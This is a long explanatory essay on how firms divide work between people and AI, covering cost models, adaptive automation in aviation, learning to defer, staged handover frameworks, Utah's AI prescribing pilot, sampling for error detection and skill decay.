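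A chain of AI steps lowers costs only once the AI is reliable enough at every step, so steady improvement in AI can suddenly change how a firm works. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, AI quality rises from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm doesn't use the AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step, and the total cost falls from 14 to about 10. Above 0.92, it does both steps, and the cost drops below 6 by the time quality reaches 0.97. A manager who tries the tool at 0.85 and again at 0.90 will see almost no difference, and could easily conclude that further progress won't matter either.

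The evidence that firms already work this way is suggestive but limited. Demirer and colleagues had a language model put the tasks of each US occupation in working order, and marked the tasks for which people were using Anthropic's Claude. These tasks came in longer runs than chance would produce, although the average run was only 1.45 tasks. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if AI also performed a task next to it. In business processes whose order practitioners had documented, people used AI less when the steps suited to it were scattered, but the researchers found no clear link across occupations. All of these are associations, and people may simply use AI more in some kinds of work than in others.

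Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks make up each job. Demirer and colleagues note that a professor wipes the board at a professor's rate of pay because finding someone cheaper in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved. AI makes broad jobs cheaper by lowering the skill they require, but it also makes narrow jobs cheaper by lowering the cost of handing work from one person to another, so the model does not predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

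### Weak links

Chaining reduces the time people spend on a process, and automation can also affect the quality of the work they still do. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described production in which one failed step ruins the whole product. He named the theory after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such production, improving any step makes the others more valuable. Autor applied the theory to automation in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022). When a machine makes some steps cheaper or more reliable, the steps left to people are worth more.

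In their 2026 working paper *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb build a model in which the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among them. When the machine takes over a task, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Suppose a worker has four hours for four tasks, and quality is 0.8 after one hour on a task, 0.9 after two and 0.95 after four. The machine does any of the tasks at 0.8, as well as the worker does in an hour.

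| Tasks given to the machine | Worker's time on each remaining task | Quality of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 hour | 0.41 |
| One | 1 hour 20 minutes | 0.49 |
| Two | 2 hours | 0.52 |
| Three | 4 hours | 0.49 |
| All four | None | 0.41 |

Quality is highest when the machine takes two tasks, although comparing worker and machine task by task would suggest that it makes no difference who does what. Even a machine that scored only 0.75 would be worth using for one or two tasks. The firm still has to decide whether the rise from 0.41 to 0.52 is worth the worker's pay. It almost certainly is for a legal contract, but it may not be for a rough first draft.

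Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes what a firm gains by automating the next, so it may pay to automate several tasks at once or none. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks workers keep limit the quality of the whole. They argue that exposure indices, which add up the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, overstate how many people will lose their work. The 2017 forecast for accounting jobs may have gone wrong partly for this reason.

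All this assumes that freed time goes into the remaining tasks. A firm can instead cut the hours, and a worker may not be able to use the extra time well. According to *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026), most models assume that workers can shift effort freely among the tasks in a job, and very few allow for shifting that is possible but costly. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth, the tasks that machines can't yet do hold back output, more so if people are slow to move into them. By default, the model lets people move instantly, which is optimistic when they have to retrain.

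AI can ease such shortages without taking over any task. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model tools that widen the range of tasks a worker can do. In their model, productivity depends heavily on the tasks that few people can do, so a tool that lets more people do one of these can raise productivity more than a tool that speeds up a task many people can already do.

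### Whose expertise the machine replaces

Automation can change the wage in the cost rule. Autor and Thompson compare two American occupations that both did a lot of routine work in 1980. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and arithmetic, leaving them to reconcile accounts and solve problems. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and over roughly four decades the clerks' pay rose by 39% while their numbers fell by 32%. Inventory clerks lost the harder part of their work, tracking and price calculations, and kept counting and stocking. More people could do that, so employment grew by 175% and pay fell by 13%.

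Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by about 18%, and employment tended to fall. The number of tasks has a separate effect, and an occupation that simply loses tasks tends to lose both jobs and pay. Vocabulary is an indirect measure of skill, and other factors also affected jobs and pay. The growth of online shopping, for example, must explain some of the increase in inventory clerks.

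Whether a task counts as expert work depends on who does it. Proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skilled part of an editorial assistant's job, so software that proofreads can help the professor and hurt the assistant. Autor and Thompson expect AI coding tools to give senior engineers more time for design, and to replace much of the expertise that junior engineers are paid for. Krass gives the example of satellite navigation, which made knowledge of a city's streets much less valuable and let far more people drive for a living.

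A firm that automates the easy half of a job may have to pay more per hour for the other half. Suppose an insurer pays a claims handler $30 an hour for a 40-hour week, and software takes over the 20 routine hours. Before paying for the software, the insurer would save $600 a week at the old wage, but only $300 if the remaining work needs someone who earns $45 an hour. A firm that automates the difficult half might save more than it expected, but it would rely on the machine for the work its staff are least able to check.

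### What the cost rule leaves out

These models include what a firm pays for and what it sells. A claimant who would rather explain an accident to a person affects the calculation only if she takes her business elsewhere. The models leave out what a trainee learns from reading a hundred routine policies, because the firm doesn't sell that learning. Autor and Thompson point out that firms can't all hire people who gained their experience elsewhere, and they expect apprenticeships and similar schemes to fill the gap. But each firm can save money by leaving the training to others. Some economists go further and model competing firms that automate more than is good even for the firms themselves.

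Most of the models also treat people's skills as fixed, though in a few, skill decays without practice. In the long-run version of the chaining model, the firm chooses how much skill each job requires and pays for exactly that much. Steps inside a chain require no skill from workers, so the firm has no reason to employ anyone who could do those steps if the machine failed.

This makes a decision look easier to reverse than it is. When the machine's price fell from $80 to $40 an hour, the firm gave it B. Suppose that after two years without practice the worker can make only 2 units of B an hour instead of 4, and that the machine's price then returns to $80. At a wage of $24 an hour, a unit of B now costs $12 by hand and $10 by machine. Under the rule, B stays with the machine, and the firm pays $10 for a unit that used to cost $6 by hand.

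## Decide case by case who handles the work

A third view is that the allocation should change with the case, the workload or the moment, because most tasks contain both easy and hard cases, and people work better at some hours than at others. Comparing performance or cost instead assigns the whole task to a person or a machine until someone revisits the decision.

Airline pilots already decide case by case which functions to automate. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes how they usually steer and control altitude themselves during take-off, may leave altitude to the automation in the climb, often hand over both for the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. If designers had to fix the division in advance, each function would be always manual or always automatic, and none of the four possible designs would be practical.

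### Adaptive automation

The idea dates from 1974, when researchers at the University of Illinois were trying to bring artificial intelligence into the cockpit for the US Air Force. They found that the pilot and the computer sometimes chose reasonable but conflicting actions. The Fitts list was little help with the many tasks that either could do acceptably. William Rouse, the engineer who developed the idea, asked, "Why should function, tasks, etc. be strictly allocated to only one performer?" in an account that Inagaki quotes.

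In adaptive automation, the machine takes on more or less of the work during a task, according to a preset criterion. Reallocating work without such a criterion may not help. For example, a strong wind may force pilots who have programmed an automatic landing to use the opposite end of the runway, which has mountains on the approach and no equipment for automatic landing. The pilots then have to fly the plane themselves just as their workload jumps.

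Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems*, describe four possible triggers for a switch. The claims office in the table is an illustration.

| Trigger | In military systems | In a claims office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical event | An enemy aircraft comes within a set range, and the ship's computer prepares a missile | A storm hits, and the software starts paying small claims alone | Ignores how well the person is coping |
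| Measured performance or workload | The operator misses too many changes on a map, and software takes over spotting targets | A handler makes too many mistakes on test files, and the software takes the routine ones | Reacts only after things have gone wrong |
| Physiological signs | Heart rate or brain signals suggest overload | A wristband reading sends files elsewhere | Costly and intrusive, and one reading can have several causes |
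| Model of the operator | The computer predicts that two tasks will compete for the pilot's eyes | The length of the queue predicts when a handler will fall behind | Only as good as the model |

The event trigger is the crudest method, but crews can predict what it will do. The US Navy's Aegis air-defence system used a deliberately small set of rules so that the officers who chose them could foresee the consequences. Measuring the person is more flexible, because a threshold that suits an average pilot gives an excellent one help too early. The measurement also has to distinguish between kinds of load, since a pilot with too much to look at may still be able to listen. Physiological signals are most useful for people who supervise machines, because they press so few buttons that there is little behaviour to measure.

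Any of these triggers can be too sensitive and switch control too often. In one experiment that Inagaki cites, control of a tracking task alternated between person and machine every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, and very short cycles disrupted performance. One remedy is to set the level at which work returns to the person well below the level at which the machine takes it over.

### Who may switch

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the system to ask for the pilot's consent, except when a delay would be disastrous. But Rouse had pointed out in 1988 that someone who badly needs help has little attention left to request it, and someone with attention to spare could probably do the task alone.

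Laboratory studies support both letting people choose when to use automation and letting the computer choose. People doing several tasks at once handled one of them more efficiently when they made the choice themselves. But leaving it to the computer seemed to work better when workload rose suddenly, and tired people were less likely to turn on the automation even when they were supposed to.

Inagaki modelled mathematically who should decide whether to abort an airliner's take-off when an engine fails. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed, called V1, and carry on if it has reached it. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge whether it is genuine, decide and act. The model accounts for false alerts, misjudgements and the consequences of deciding wrongly or late. Under the model, neither the pilot nor the computer should always decide. The pilot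 should decide far below V1, but the computer should do so very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, it depends on the situation. In experiments, people shown a plain "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" were less accurate than when authority passed between person and computer.

It is therefore better to decide who can switch the work between people and computers by how much time is available than by a general rule that favors one or the other. A claims handler usually has hours, so an insurer loses little by requiring the handler's consent.

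### What the experiments found

In 1992 Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) provided better evidence. In a flight simulation, participants did two tasks by hand while watching an automated system that monitored the engines. For the first 40 minutes they caught few of its failures. Some of them then took over the engine task for ten minutes, and after it went back to the machine they caught significantly more. Doing the task again helped both when everyone in a group got it back on a schedule and when only those who were monitoring badly did.

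Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, varied the level of automation (how much the machine did) and its duration (20%, 40% or 60% of the time spent on the main task). Level mainly affected performance and awareness of the situation. Low levels gave the best performance, while intermediate levels improved awareness but not performance. Duration mainly affected workload, and longer periods of automation left people more attention for a second task. Combining the best level with the best duration did not produce the best result, so a designer can't choose them separately.

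The most impressive figures come from *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009). Sixteen young adults ran simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions with a robot aircraft and a robot ground vehicle, and had to notice when symbols moved on a map. In some missions, software took over identifying targets halfway through (fixed automation). In others, the software took over only if the person had noticed fewer than half of the movements so far (adaptive automation).

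| | No automation | Fixed automation | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, as rated by participants out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

The difference between fixed and adaptive automation was statistically significant for map changes and workload but not for the questions. The adaptive rule is unlikely to explain this difference, though. Participants did so badly before the halfway point that the rule switched on the software in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, at the same moment as in the fixed ones. People received almost identical help under both conditions, so the extra 15 points must have some other cause, possibly chance. The experiment is good evidence that automation helps overloaded people, but weak evidence that adaptive automation helps them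 more.

### Learning to defer

Offices must decide which cases a machine should pass to a person, but they seldom need to switch control within seconds. The traditional approach, which dates to C. K. Chow's work in 1970, lets a model decline to answer when its confidence is too low. This approach does not account for how well the person handles those cases.

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, in which the choice between answering a case and passing it on also depends on who will receive it. Its example is a model that looks for melanoma and is poor at recognising a type without pigment. Under the traditional approach, the model should pass those patients to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor is biased against some group of patients, a less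 biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the doctor.

The rule is to pass a case to a person when

expected loss if the machine decides > expected loss if the person decides + cost of the handover

Suppose an error causes a loss of 100, and handing a case to a person causes a loss of 1. On a certain kind of case, the machine errs 5% of the time and the person 3%. The expected loss is 5 if the machine decides and 3 + 1 = 4 if the person does, so the person should decide. If a new version of the machine errs only 3% of the time, its expected loss falls to 3 and the machine should decide, even though the person is as accurate as before. The machine should decide whenever its error rate is below 4%. This threshold depends on the stakes: it falls to 3.1% if an error causes a loss of 1,000, and rises to 8% if an error causes a loss of only 20.

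Sorting cases this way can beat giving them all to the better performer. As an example, we can use the invented scores from earlier and assume that 200 of every 1,000 claims are unusual.

| | 800 ordinary claims | 200 unusual claims | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides | 780 right | 120 right | 900 |
| Handler decides | 660 right | 140 right | 800 |
| Software decides ordinary claims, handler unusual ones | 780 right | 140 right | 920 |

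The handler is less accurate than the software overall but more accurate on the unusual claims, so the combination achieves synergy, with 92 in 100 decisions correct. At the costs used earlier ($300 per error and $20 of a handler's time per claim), the 20 extra correct decisions save $6,000 and the 200 handovers cost $4,000, a net gain of $2,000. If an update raises the software's accuracy on unusual claims from 60% to 65%, the handler prevents only ten errors. That saves $3,000, less than the handovers cost, so the software should handle every claim.

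Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train a model to apply the rule. A model that chooses among, say, ten answers gets an eleventh output that means "pass it on". Each training example includes the correct answer and the answer that the expert gave. Training minimises

−log p(correct answer) − log p(pass it on)

where p is the share that the model assigns to each output, and the second term applies only when the expert was right. In the ideal case, each output's share ends up proportional to the chance that choosing it would be right. For an unusual claim, the software's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and the handler's a 70% chance, so "pass it on" gets the larger share. A handover cost can go into the same calculation.

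Training the two parts together also lets a small model specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with a majority group that the expert always classifies correctly and a minority group that a simple model could learn. A simple model trained alone has to fit both groups and fits neither well. If it can pass cases to the expert, it learns the minority group and leaves the majority to the expert. They expect such gains to be largest when data or model capacity is limited, so they may be smaller for today's large models.

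Both papers mostly test algorithms. Madras and colleagues tested theirs with simulated decision-makers, some accurate, some biased and some inconsistent. Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for tasks such as reading chest X-rays, along with recorded human labels for a set of everyday images. These tests don't show how real people respond to a steady stream of cases passed on by a machine. Some programmes use the idea with real staff, including a Swedish breast-screening trial that sorted scans by risk.

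### What the rule needs

The machine's confidence has to be calibrated, so that it is right in about 90% of the cases where it reports 90% confidence. If the claims software is as confident about unusual claims as about ordinary ones, it passes none of the unusual ones to a person, and accuracy stays at 90%. The errors go unnoticed because no person checks those claims.

The insurer also needs to know how often its handlers are wrong on each kind of claim. Once the software starts sorting claims, handlers see only the ones it sends them, so the insurer's error figures for the rest go out of date. Even among the claims handlers do see, a wrongful refusal goes unrecorded if the claimant never complains. The insurer can address both problems by sending a random sample of claims to both a handler and the software and having a senior colleague establish the right answer. This costs money every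 week, so it is easy to cut.

Finally, someone has to be free to take the case. If handlers have time for 120 of the 200 unusual claims, the software should send the 120 where a person would help most. This has the same effect as raising the minimum benefit required for a handover until the staff can handle every claim they are sent. After a storm brings a surge of unusual claims, that minimum rises sharply and the software keeps more of the claims it handles worst.

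Newer work relaxes some of the original assumptions. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers choosing among several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that learning to defer treats the person's behaviour as fixed and doesn't share the machine's information with them. In their own model, the person sees the machine's recommendation and treats it as independent evidence even when it rests on facts they already have, like a doctor who counts a test result twice. The best arrangement then depends on how much of their information the person and the machine have in common.

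| Shared information | Best arrangement as the machine improves |
|---|---|
| Little | Person with advice, then machine alone |
| A moderate amount | Person alone, then person with advice, then machine alone |
| Most of it | Person alone, then machine alone |

In every row, the machine ends up doing the work alone unless people get better at using its advice. For now, an insurer has another reason to withhold the software's recommendation from handlers who receive an unusual claim: they have probably read the same documents as the software.

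### Sharing work with robots

In factories, the decision often depends on the worker's physical strain or fatigue. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems that decide during the work whether a person or a robot does the next step. One scores the worker's posture and favours the robot when the strain passes a safe limit. Another estimates fatigue from the worker's movements, moves tasks to the robot when fatigue gets too high, and returns them when the worker has recovered. When a job can't be split into steps, the robot can follow the person's movements at first, then take on more of the effort as sensors on the shoulder detect that the muscles are tiring.

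Other systems respond to workers' mental load or preferences. In one, the robot's goal is speed and the worker's is low stress, and the system learns from the worker's heart signals when the robot should give way. Some let workers refuse a task and are then less likely to offer it again. One uses a language model so that a worker can say "I have a headache" and get a different plan.

The difficulty of a task can also determine who does it. One robot acts only when it is confident of finishing. In another system, if the robot fails at a step, the system switches to a plan in which the person does it. These approaches come closest to learning to defer and have the same weakness, because language models and similar systems are often overconfident in ambiguous situations.

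Tiredness is a better trigger than most for moving a task back and forth between a worker and a machine, because it builds up gradually, sensors can detect it, and rest reverses it. The worker who takes the task back also did it an hour ago, so they still have the skill. But Lagomarsino and colleagues note that many methods for sharing effort work for only one task and don't generalise easily. The field also has no agreed way to weigh a worker's strain against the speed of the production line.

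### Surprises, authority and the hard cases

When work shifts between people and machines, the people may not know what the machine is doing. Inagaki describes two crashes where this happened with ordinary automation. Near Strasbourg in 1991, the pilots meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that descends at 3,300 feet a minute. At Nagoya in 1994, a pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing, then tried to land anyway, and the pilot and autopilot pushed the aircraft in opposite directions. Adaptive automation also reallocates work without the crew ordering it, so it could make such confusion more common.

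The usual reply is to announce each switch, as in the 2009 experiment, and to keep the rules few enough for people to learn. It also helps if operators tell the computer what they plan to do, but this adds to the workload the system was meant to reduce. If the computer predicts their plans instead, a wrong prediction causes new surprises.

Confusion over who is in charge is a serious objection in a cockpit, where the pilot and the machine can act on the same controls at once. Designers can reduce it by deciding in advance who has authority in each situation, as in the take-off example. Such confusion matters much less for learning to defer, since each claim has one decider and the office can record who it was. The people involved must still accept the arrangement, and *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists willingness to delegate responsibility among the conditions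 for moving work to the machine.

The objection that people end up with only the hardest cases is the most difficult to answer. In social media moderation, for example, software already removes what is easy to detect and human moderators judge the rest. Such a job is a strain, and people may also lose skills they kept up on ordinary work. The rule may then go wrong, because it relies on an error rate that the insurer measured when handlers had a mixed workload. If that rate rises from 30% to 35% on unusual claims, handovers cost more than they save, and under the rule those claims go to the software too.

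An insurer can send handlers some ordinary claims, as in the four-stage design, but under the rule this is purely a loss. Handlers get 82.5% of ordinary claims right and the software gets 97.5% right, so sending handlers 20 a week means three more errors, which cost $900 in total, plus $400 of handlers' time. That $1,300 comes out of the $2,000 gained by sorting the claims. Sending 50 would cost $3,250, more than the gain.

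## Hand work over in stages, with tests and a way back

Sorting cases between people and software works only if someone knows how often each is wrong, and software that is new to a job has no track record there. A fourth view is that a task should pass to the machine in small steps over months. The machine starts with little freedom while people measure its results on the actual work. They give it more freedom when the results are good enough and take it away if the results get worse. Unlike adaptive automation, which moves work back and forth as conditions change, a staged handover changes the usual division of work based on evidence about the machine.

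### Three frameworks and one insurance claim

Three frameworks from 2026 help an organisation judge how far to hand a task over to machines. RAND, an American research organisation, published one in May in its paper *Automating Knowledge Work*. Society Speaks' discussion page on the paper, also titled *Automating Knowledge Work* (2026), describes the framework as a systematic way to evaluate when and how to use AI for knowledge tasks. The framework's four criteria are criticality, accuracy, novelty and observability.

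*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is about AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work by themselves. It covers people delegating to agents, and agents delegating to each other or to people. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) covers a smaller setting, a team that plans its work in short cycles, as most software teams do.

The three overlap a good deal under different names. The table below matches them roughly, and its last column applies them to deciding whether a policy covers a loss.

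| What to find out | RAND | HAIF | Intelligent delegation | The coverage decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much harm an error does | Criticality | Consequence of error | Criticality, reversibility | Modest for a small payment, serious for a wrongful refusal |
| Whether anyone can tell that a result is wrong | Observability | Verifiability | Verifiability, subjectivity | Partly: the policy is there to read, but a witness may be lying |
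| How well the machine does this work | Accuracy | Demonstrated capability | Certificates and past record | Unknown until someone tests it |
| How unfamiliar the work is | Novelty | Structuredness | Uncertainty | Low for a cracked windscreen, high for a new kind of flood damage |

Under HAIF, a team rates each task on the four inputs and looks up the ratings in a matrix, which either places the task in one of four tiers or rules out using AI for it.

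| Tier | The machine's part | How people check it | Cycles before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, assisted | Helps a person who does the work | As part of doing the work | 3 |
| 2, supervised | Produces the result | A person reviews each one before it goes out | 5 |
| 3, monitored | Produces the result | A sample afterwards, 20% at first, plus automatic checks | 8 |
| 4, bounded | Works alone within set limits | Exceptions and periodic audits | None |

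Small payments have medium consequences, so under the matrix the software can start at tier 1 as a pilot and rise to tier 3 at most. Refusals have high consequences, so the matrix does not allow AI to be used for them at the start. Even with a long and excellent record, the software could reach only tier 2, where a handler reviews every refusal.

That creates a problem that Bara does not discuss. A machine's capability rating can improve only through evidence from lower tiers, and there is no such evidence for a task the machine is not allowed to do. Read literally, the matrix would never let an untried machine handle refusals. The insurer can get round this by running the software silently on claims that handlers have already decided and comparing its answers with theirs.

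Promotion also requires an error rate below the tier's threshold, no critical errors, and enough people to do the checking. One critical error is enough to demote a task, and any team member can demote one without asking permission. Bara deliberately made demotion much easier than promotion, because organisations under pressure tend to keep delegating more. Every result has a named person who answers for it, whatever the tier. Teams also reserve some tasks for people so that they stay in practice.

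Tomašev and colleagues leave the decision to whoever delegates the task, which may be an AI. Their central rule is that nobody should delegate a task unless someone can verify the result precisely. If that is impossible, the delegator splits the task until each piece can be checked. An insurer could check mechanically whether the customer had paid the premium, whether the loss fell within the policy's dates and whether the bills add up. Splitting the task does not make it easier to check whether the claimant left the door unlocked, so a handler would keep that piece.

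A firm that follows the DeepMind rule loses some of the time saved by chaining steps, but it can tell more exactly what went wrong. In the earlier three-step claim, checking after every step took the handler over ten minutes longer than checking once at the end.

The two frameworks also differ in when reviews happen. A HAIF team reviews its tiers at the end of each cycle, or sooner if an error requires it. Tomašev and colleagues call for continuous reassessment and let a delegator replace the agent in the middle of a task. Triggers include a changed goal, an outage, a failed check, an overspent budget, a security alert and an agent that stops responding. They also account for the overhead of switching and let small, safe tasks skip the whole procedure.

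Nobody has shown that either proposal works. Tomašev and colleagues propose theirs largely for markets of AI agents that are only starting to form. Bara leaves field tests to later work, calls the cycle counts and sampling rates reasoned estimates, and demonstrates the method on an invented but believable software team. In the example, a reviewer catches code that passes its tests but contradicts the specification, a faulty test slips past the sample, and somebody commits a file without the required review. The team had also placed its user documentation at tier 2, where it needed heavy revision. The nearest row of the matrix gives tier 1, so the team promoted that task too early.

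### Testing on one's own work

Published benchmarks are a poor source for an organisation's first evidence. *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) argues that a higher benchmark score does not reliably mean that a system is better at knowledge work.

In Hong's November 2026 study, Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, graded the work of six models by hand against the standard it sets for its staff, and all six fell short. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so a buyer who relied on the index would have seen no reason to prefer either.

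Fable's average of about 82% over many tasks is the wrong number for deciding whether to stop reviewing one of them, because work that is four-fifths right still needs someone who can find the errors. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

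Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, has done something similar with real client jobs. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, Upwork's data suggest that work on the site consists of roughly 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks. That is few enough to test one by one.

An insurer could test the software on 300 closed claims, drawn at random, for which senior handlers have agreed on the right answers. At half an hour a claim and $60 an hour, this costs $9,000. The insurer can reuse the answers to test the next model, so a retest costs little more than the computing if the result is simply "pay" or "refuse". If the software writes letters or reports, a person has to read them in every test. A score of 90% on 300 claims has a margin of error of about three points either way. That is precise enough to tell the software from handlers who get 80% right, but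 not to rank two good products that differ by a point.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

A recent example of a staged handover is Nolla Health's pilot in Utah, where an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The company announced in October 2026 that the state had authorised the pilot, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Utah is the first state to allow this, and the decision has started a debate over safety and oversight, according to Vohnoutka (2026), in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*. The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments, and Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages of physician review.

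| Patients | The physician's part | Nearest HAIF tier |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 2 |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions after the AI has made them | Between 2 and 3 |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | 3 |

The important step comes after patient 100, when a physician who spots a bad prescription may no longer be able to stop it before the patient has the cream. Losing that safeguard matters less here than it would for many other drugs, because a patient can usually stop using a cream that irritates the skin.

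Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain state rules for 12 months, and only for the activities in Nolla's proposal. All parties must sign any amendment to the methods and safety protocols. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from what the AI produces. Patients who are physically harmed can still sue under any law the agreement does not waive. The agreement also states that it does not endorse the technology. The department says the purpose of such trials is to gather data on real effects before making policy.

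The stages are counts of patients, and a count becomes a test only if someone has decided in advance how many corrections would block the next stage. Counting patients also doesn't ensure much variety, since the first 100 could nearly all have mild, ordinary acne. An earlier Utah pilot, in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions, handled this better. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10% at random. A good record with one class therefore doesn't exempt another from the initial checks.

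### What a sample can detect

Suppose that the AI gets 1% of prescriptions seriously wrong, at random. The chance that a sample of n prescriptions contains at least one of these is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The last column below assumes a reviewer who notices only half of the faults in front of them.

| Prescriptions checked | Chance that the sample contains a fault | Chance that the reviewer notices one |
|---|---|---|
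| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 400 | 98% | 87% |

If 1% of a machine's prescriptions are wrong, a physician who checks the first 100 has a better than one-in-three chance of finding no errors, even if the physician would catch every one. After 100 checks with no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3%. It takes 300 such checks to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1%.

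How much a sample reveals depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the share of prescriptions checked. A 10% sample gives 50 checks a week to a service that issues 500 prescriptions and 300 to one that issues 3,000, so a small service has to check a larger share to learn as much. A service can combine its weekly samples, but faulty prescriptions go out in the meantime. With 1,000 prescriptions and 50 checks a week, a sample first contains a fault after about two and a half weeks on average, and by then about 25 patients have received a faulty prescription.

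Small changes are even harder to detect. The claims software in the earlier example pays 700 claims a week and gets 5% of them wrong, which the insurer accepts. At HAIF's starting checking rate of 20%, handlers would check 140 payments a week and expect to find seven errors. If an update raised the error rate to 6%, they would expect between eight and nine, and nobody would notice the difference in one week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, handlers would need to check about 3,100 payments, which would take 22 weeks.

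Random samples are poorly suited to finding faults that cluster. If all the bad prescriptions go to the 5% of patients who already use another skin medicine, and one in five of those patients gets one, ten checks within the group would include at least one bad prescription 89% of the time. But a physician who knows where prescribing tends to go wrong has to suspect the group first. A sensible scheme would split the weekly checks between a random sample and the cases that such a physician worries about.

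### Where staged handover breaks down

The evidence from each stage applies to only one version of the machine. Under HAIF, a task needs at least sixteen two-week cycles, or 32 weeks, to climb from tier 1 to tier 4. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI was already grading GPT-6.2 Astra in November. At that pace, no task will reach tier 4 if every new model starts again as unproven. Letting a new model inherit its predecessor's tier avoids this, but it means trusting an untested machine on old evidence. Re-running a saved set of cases is a compromise that is probably good enough for common faults. It gives little information about rare faults or about claims unlike those in the set, and the set becomes outdated as policies and customers change.

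Human checkers are a second weak point. Bara notes that the better the machine becomes, the harder it is to justify the cost of checking it. Tomašev and colleagues add that following an agent's long chain of reasoning tires people and makes them unreliable at spotting errors. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) argues that approval means something only when the approver can inspect the evidence, ask for more checks and overrule the machine. Otherwise approval is a formality, and the approver may be blamed for a result they could not control. One of Bara's remedies is to plant known errors among the cases. If a reviewer finds only ten of 20, the insurer knows it needs about twice as many checks. Bara expects such measures to be among the first that teams drop under pressure.

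The third problem is returning work to people. Any member of a HAIF team can demote a task immediately, but people must be available to do it. If the claims software fails and 700 claims a week return to handlers at half an hour each, the insurer needs 350 hours of work a week, or about nine full-time handlers, whom it may no longer employ. Those who remain may be out of practice. In Bara's scenario, a developer admits they haven't written a unit test from scratch in three months, and the team responds with a cycle of work without AI.

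Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, describes a case in which the skills needed for a way back were nearly lost. Many American government systems run on COBOL, a programming language that introductory courses rarely teach because people have thought it obsolete for decades. When 24 million workers lost their jobs at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to call COBOL programmers out of retirement to keep unemployment benefits running. Training had dried up without anyone deciding to give up the skill. Price fears the same could happen to other essential work if employers, or students choosing a career, assume too early that automation is permanent. Price proposes public support for training and maintaining skills, so that a reserve of workers exists whatever AI turns out to do.

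Utah can easily end its pilot for now, because the agreement lapses after a year unless the parties extend it, and the state's doctors still treat acne every day. If services like Nolla's took over most of that work, ending the pilot would mean finding appointments for all of their patients, and a regulator who saw a worrying sample would face a much harder decision.

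## Keep people practised, even at a cost in output

A firm can take a task back from a machine only if someone can still do it. On the fifth view, choosing who does a task is therefore also a choice about skill, because when a machine takes over, the person who used to do the task loses practice. It may be worth giving up some output to keep that person able to step in.

### Bainbridge's argument

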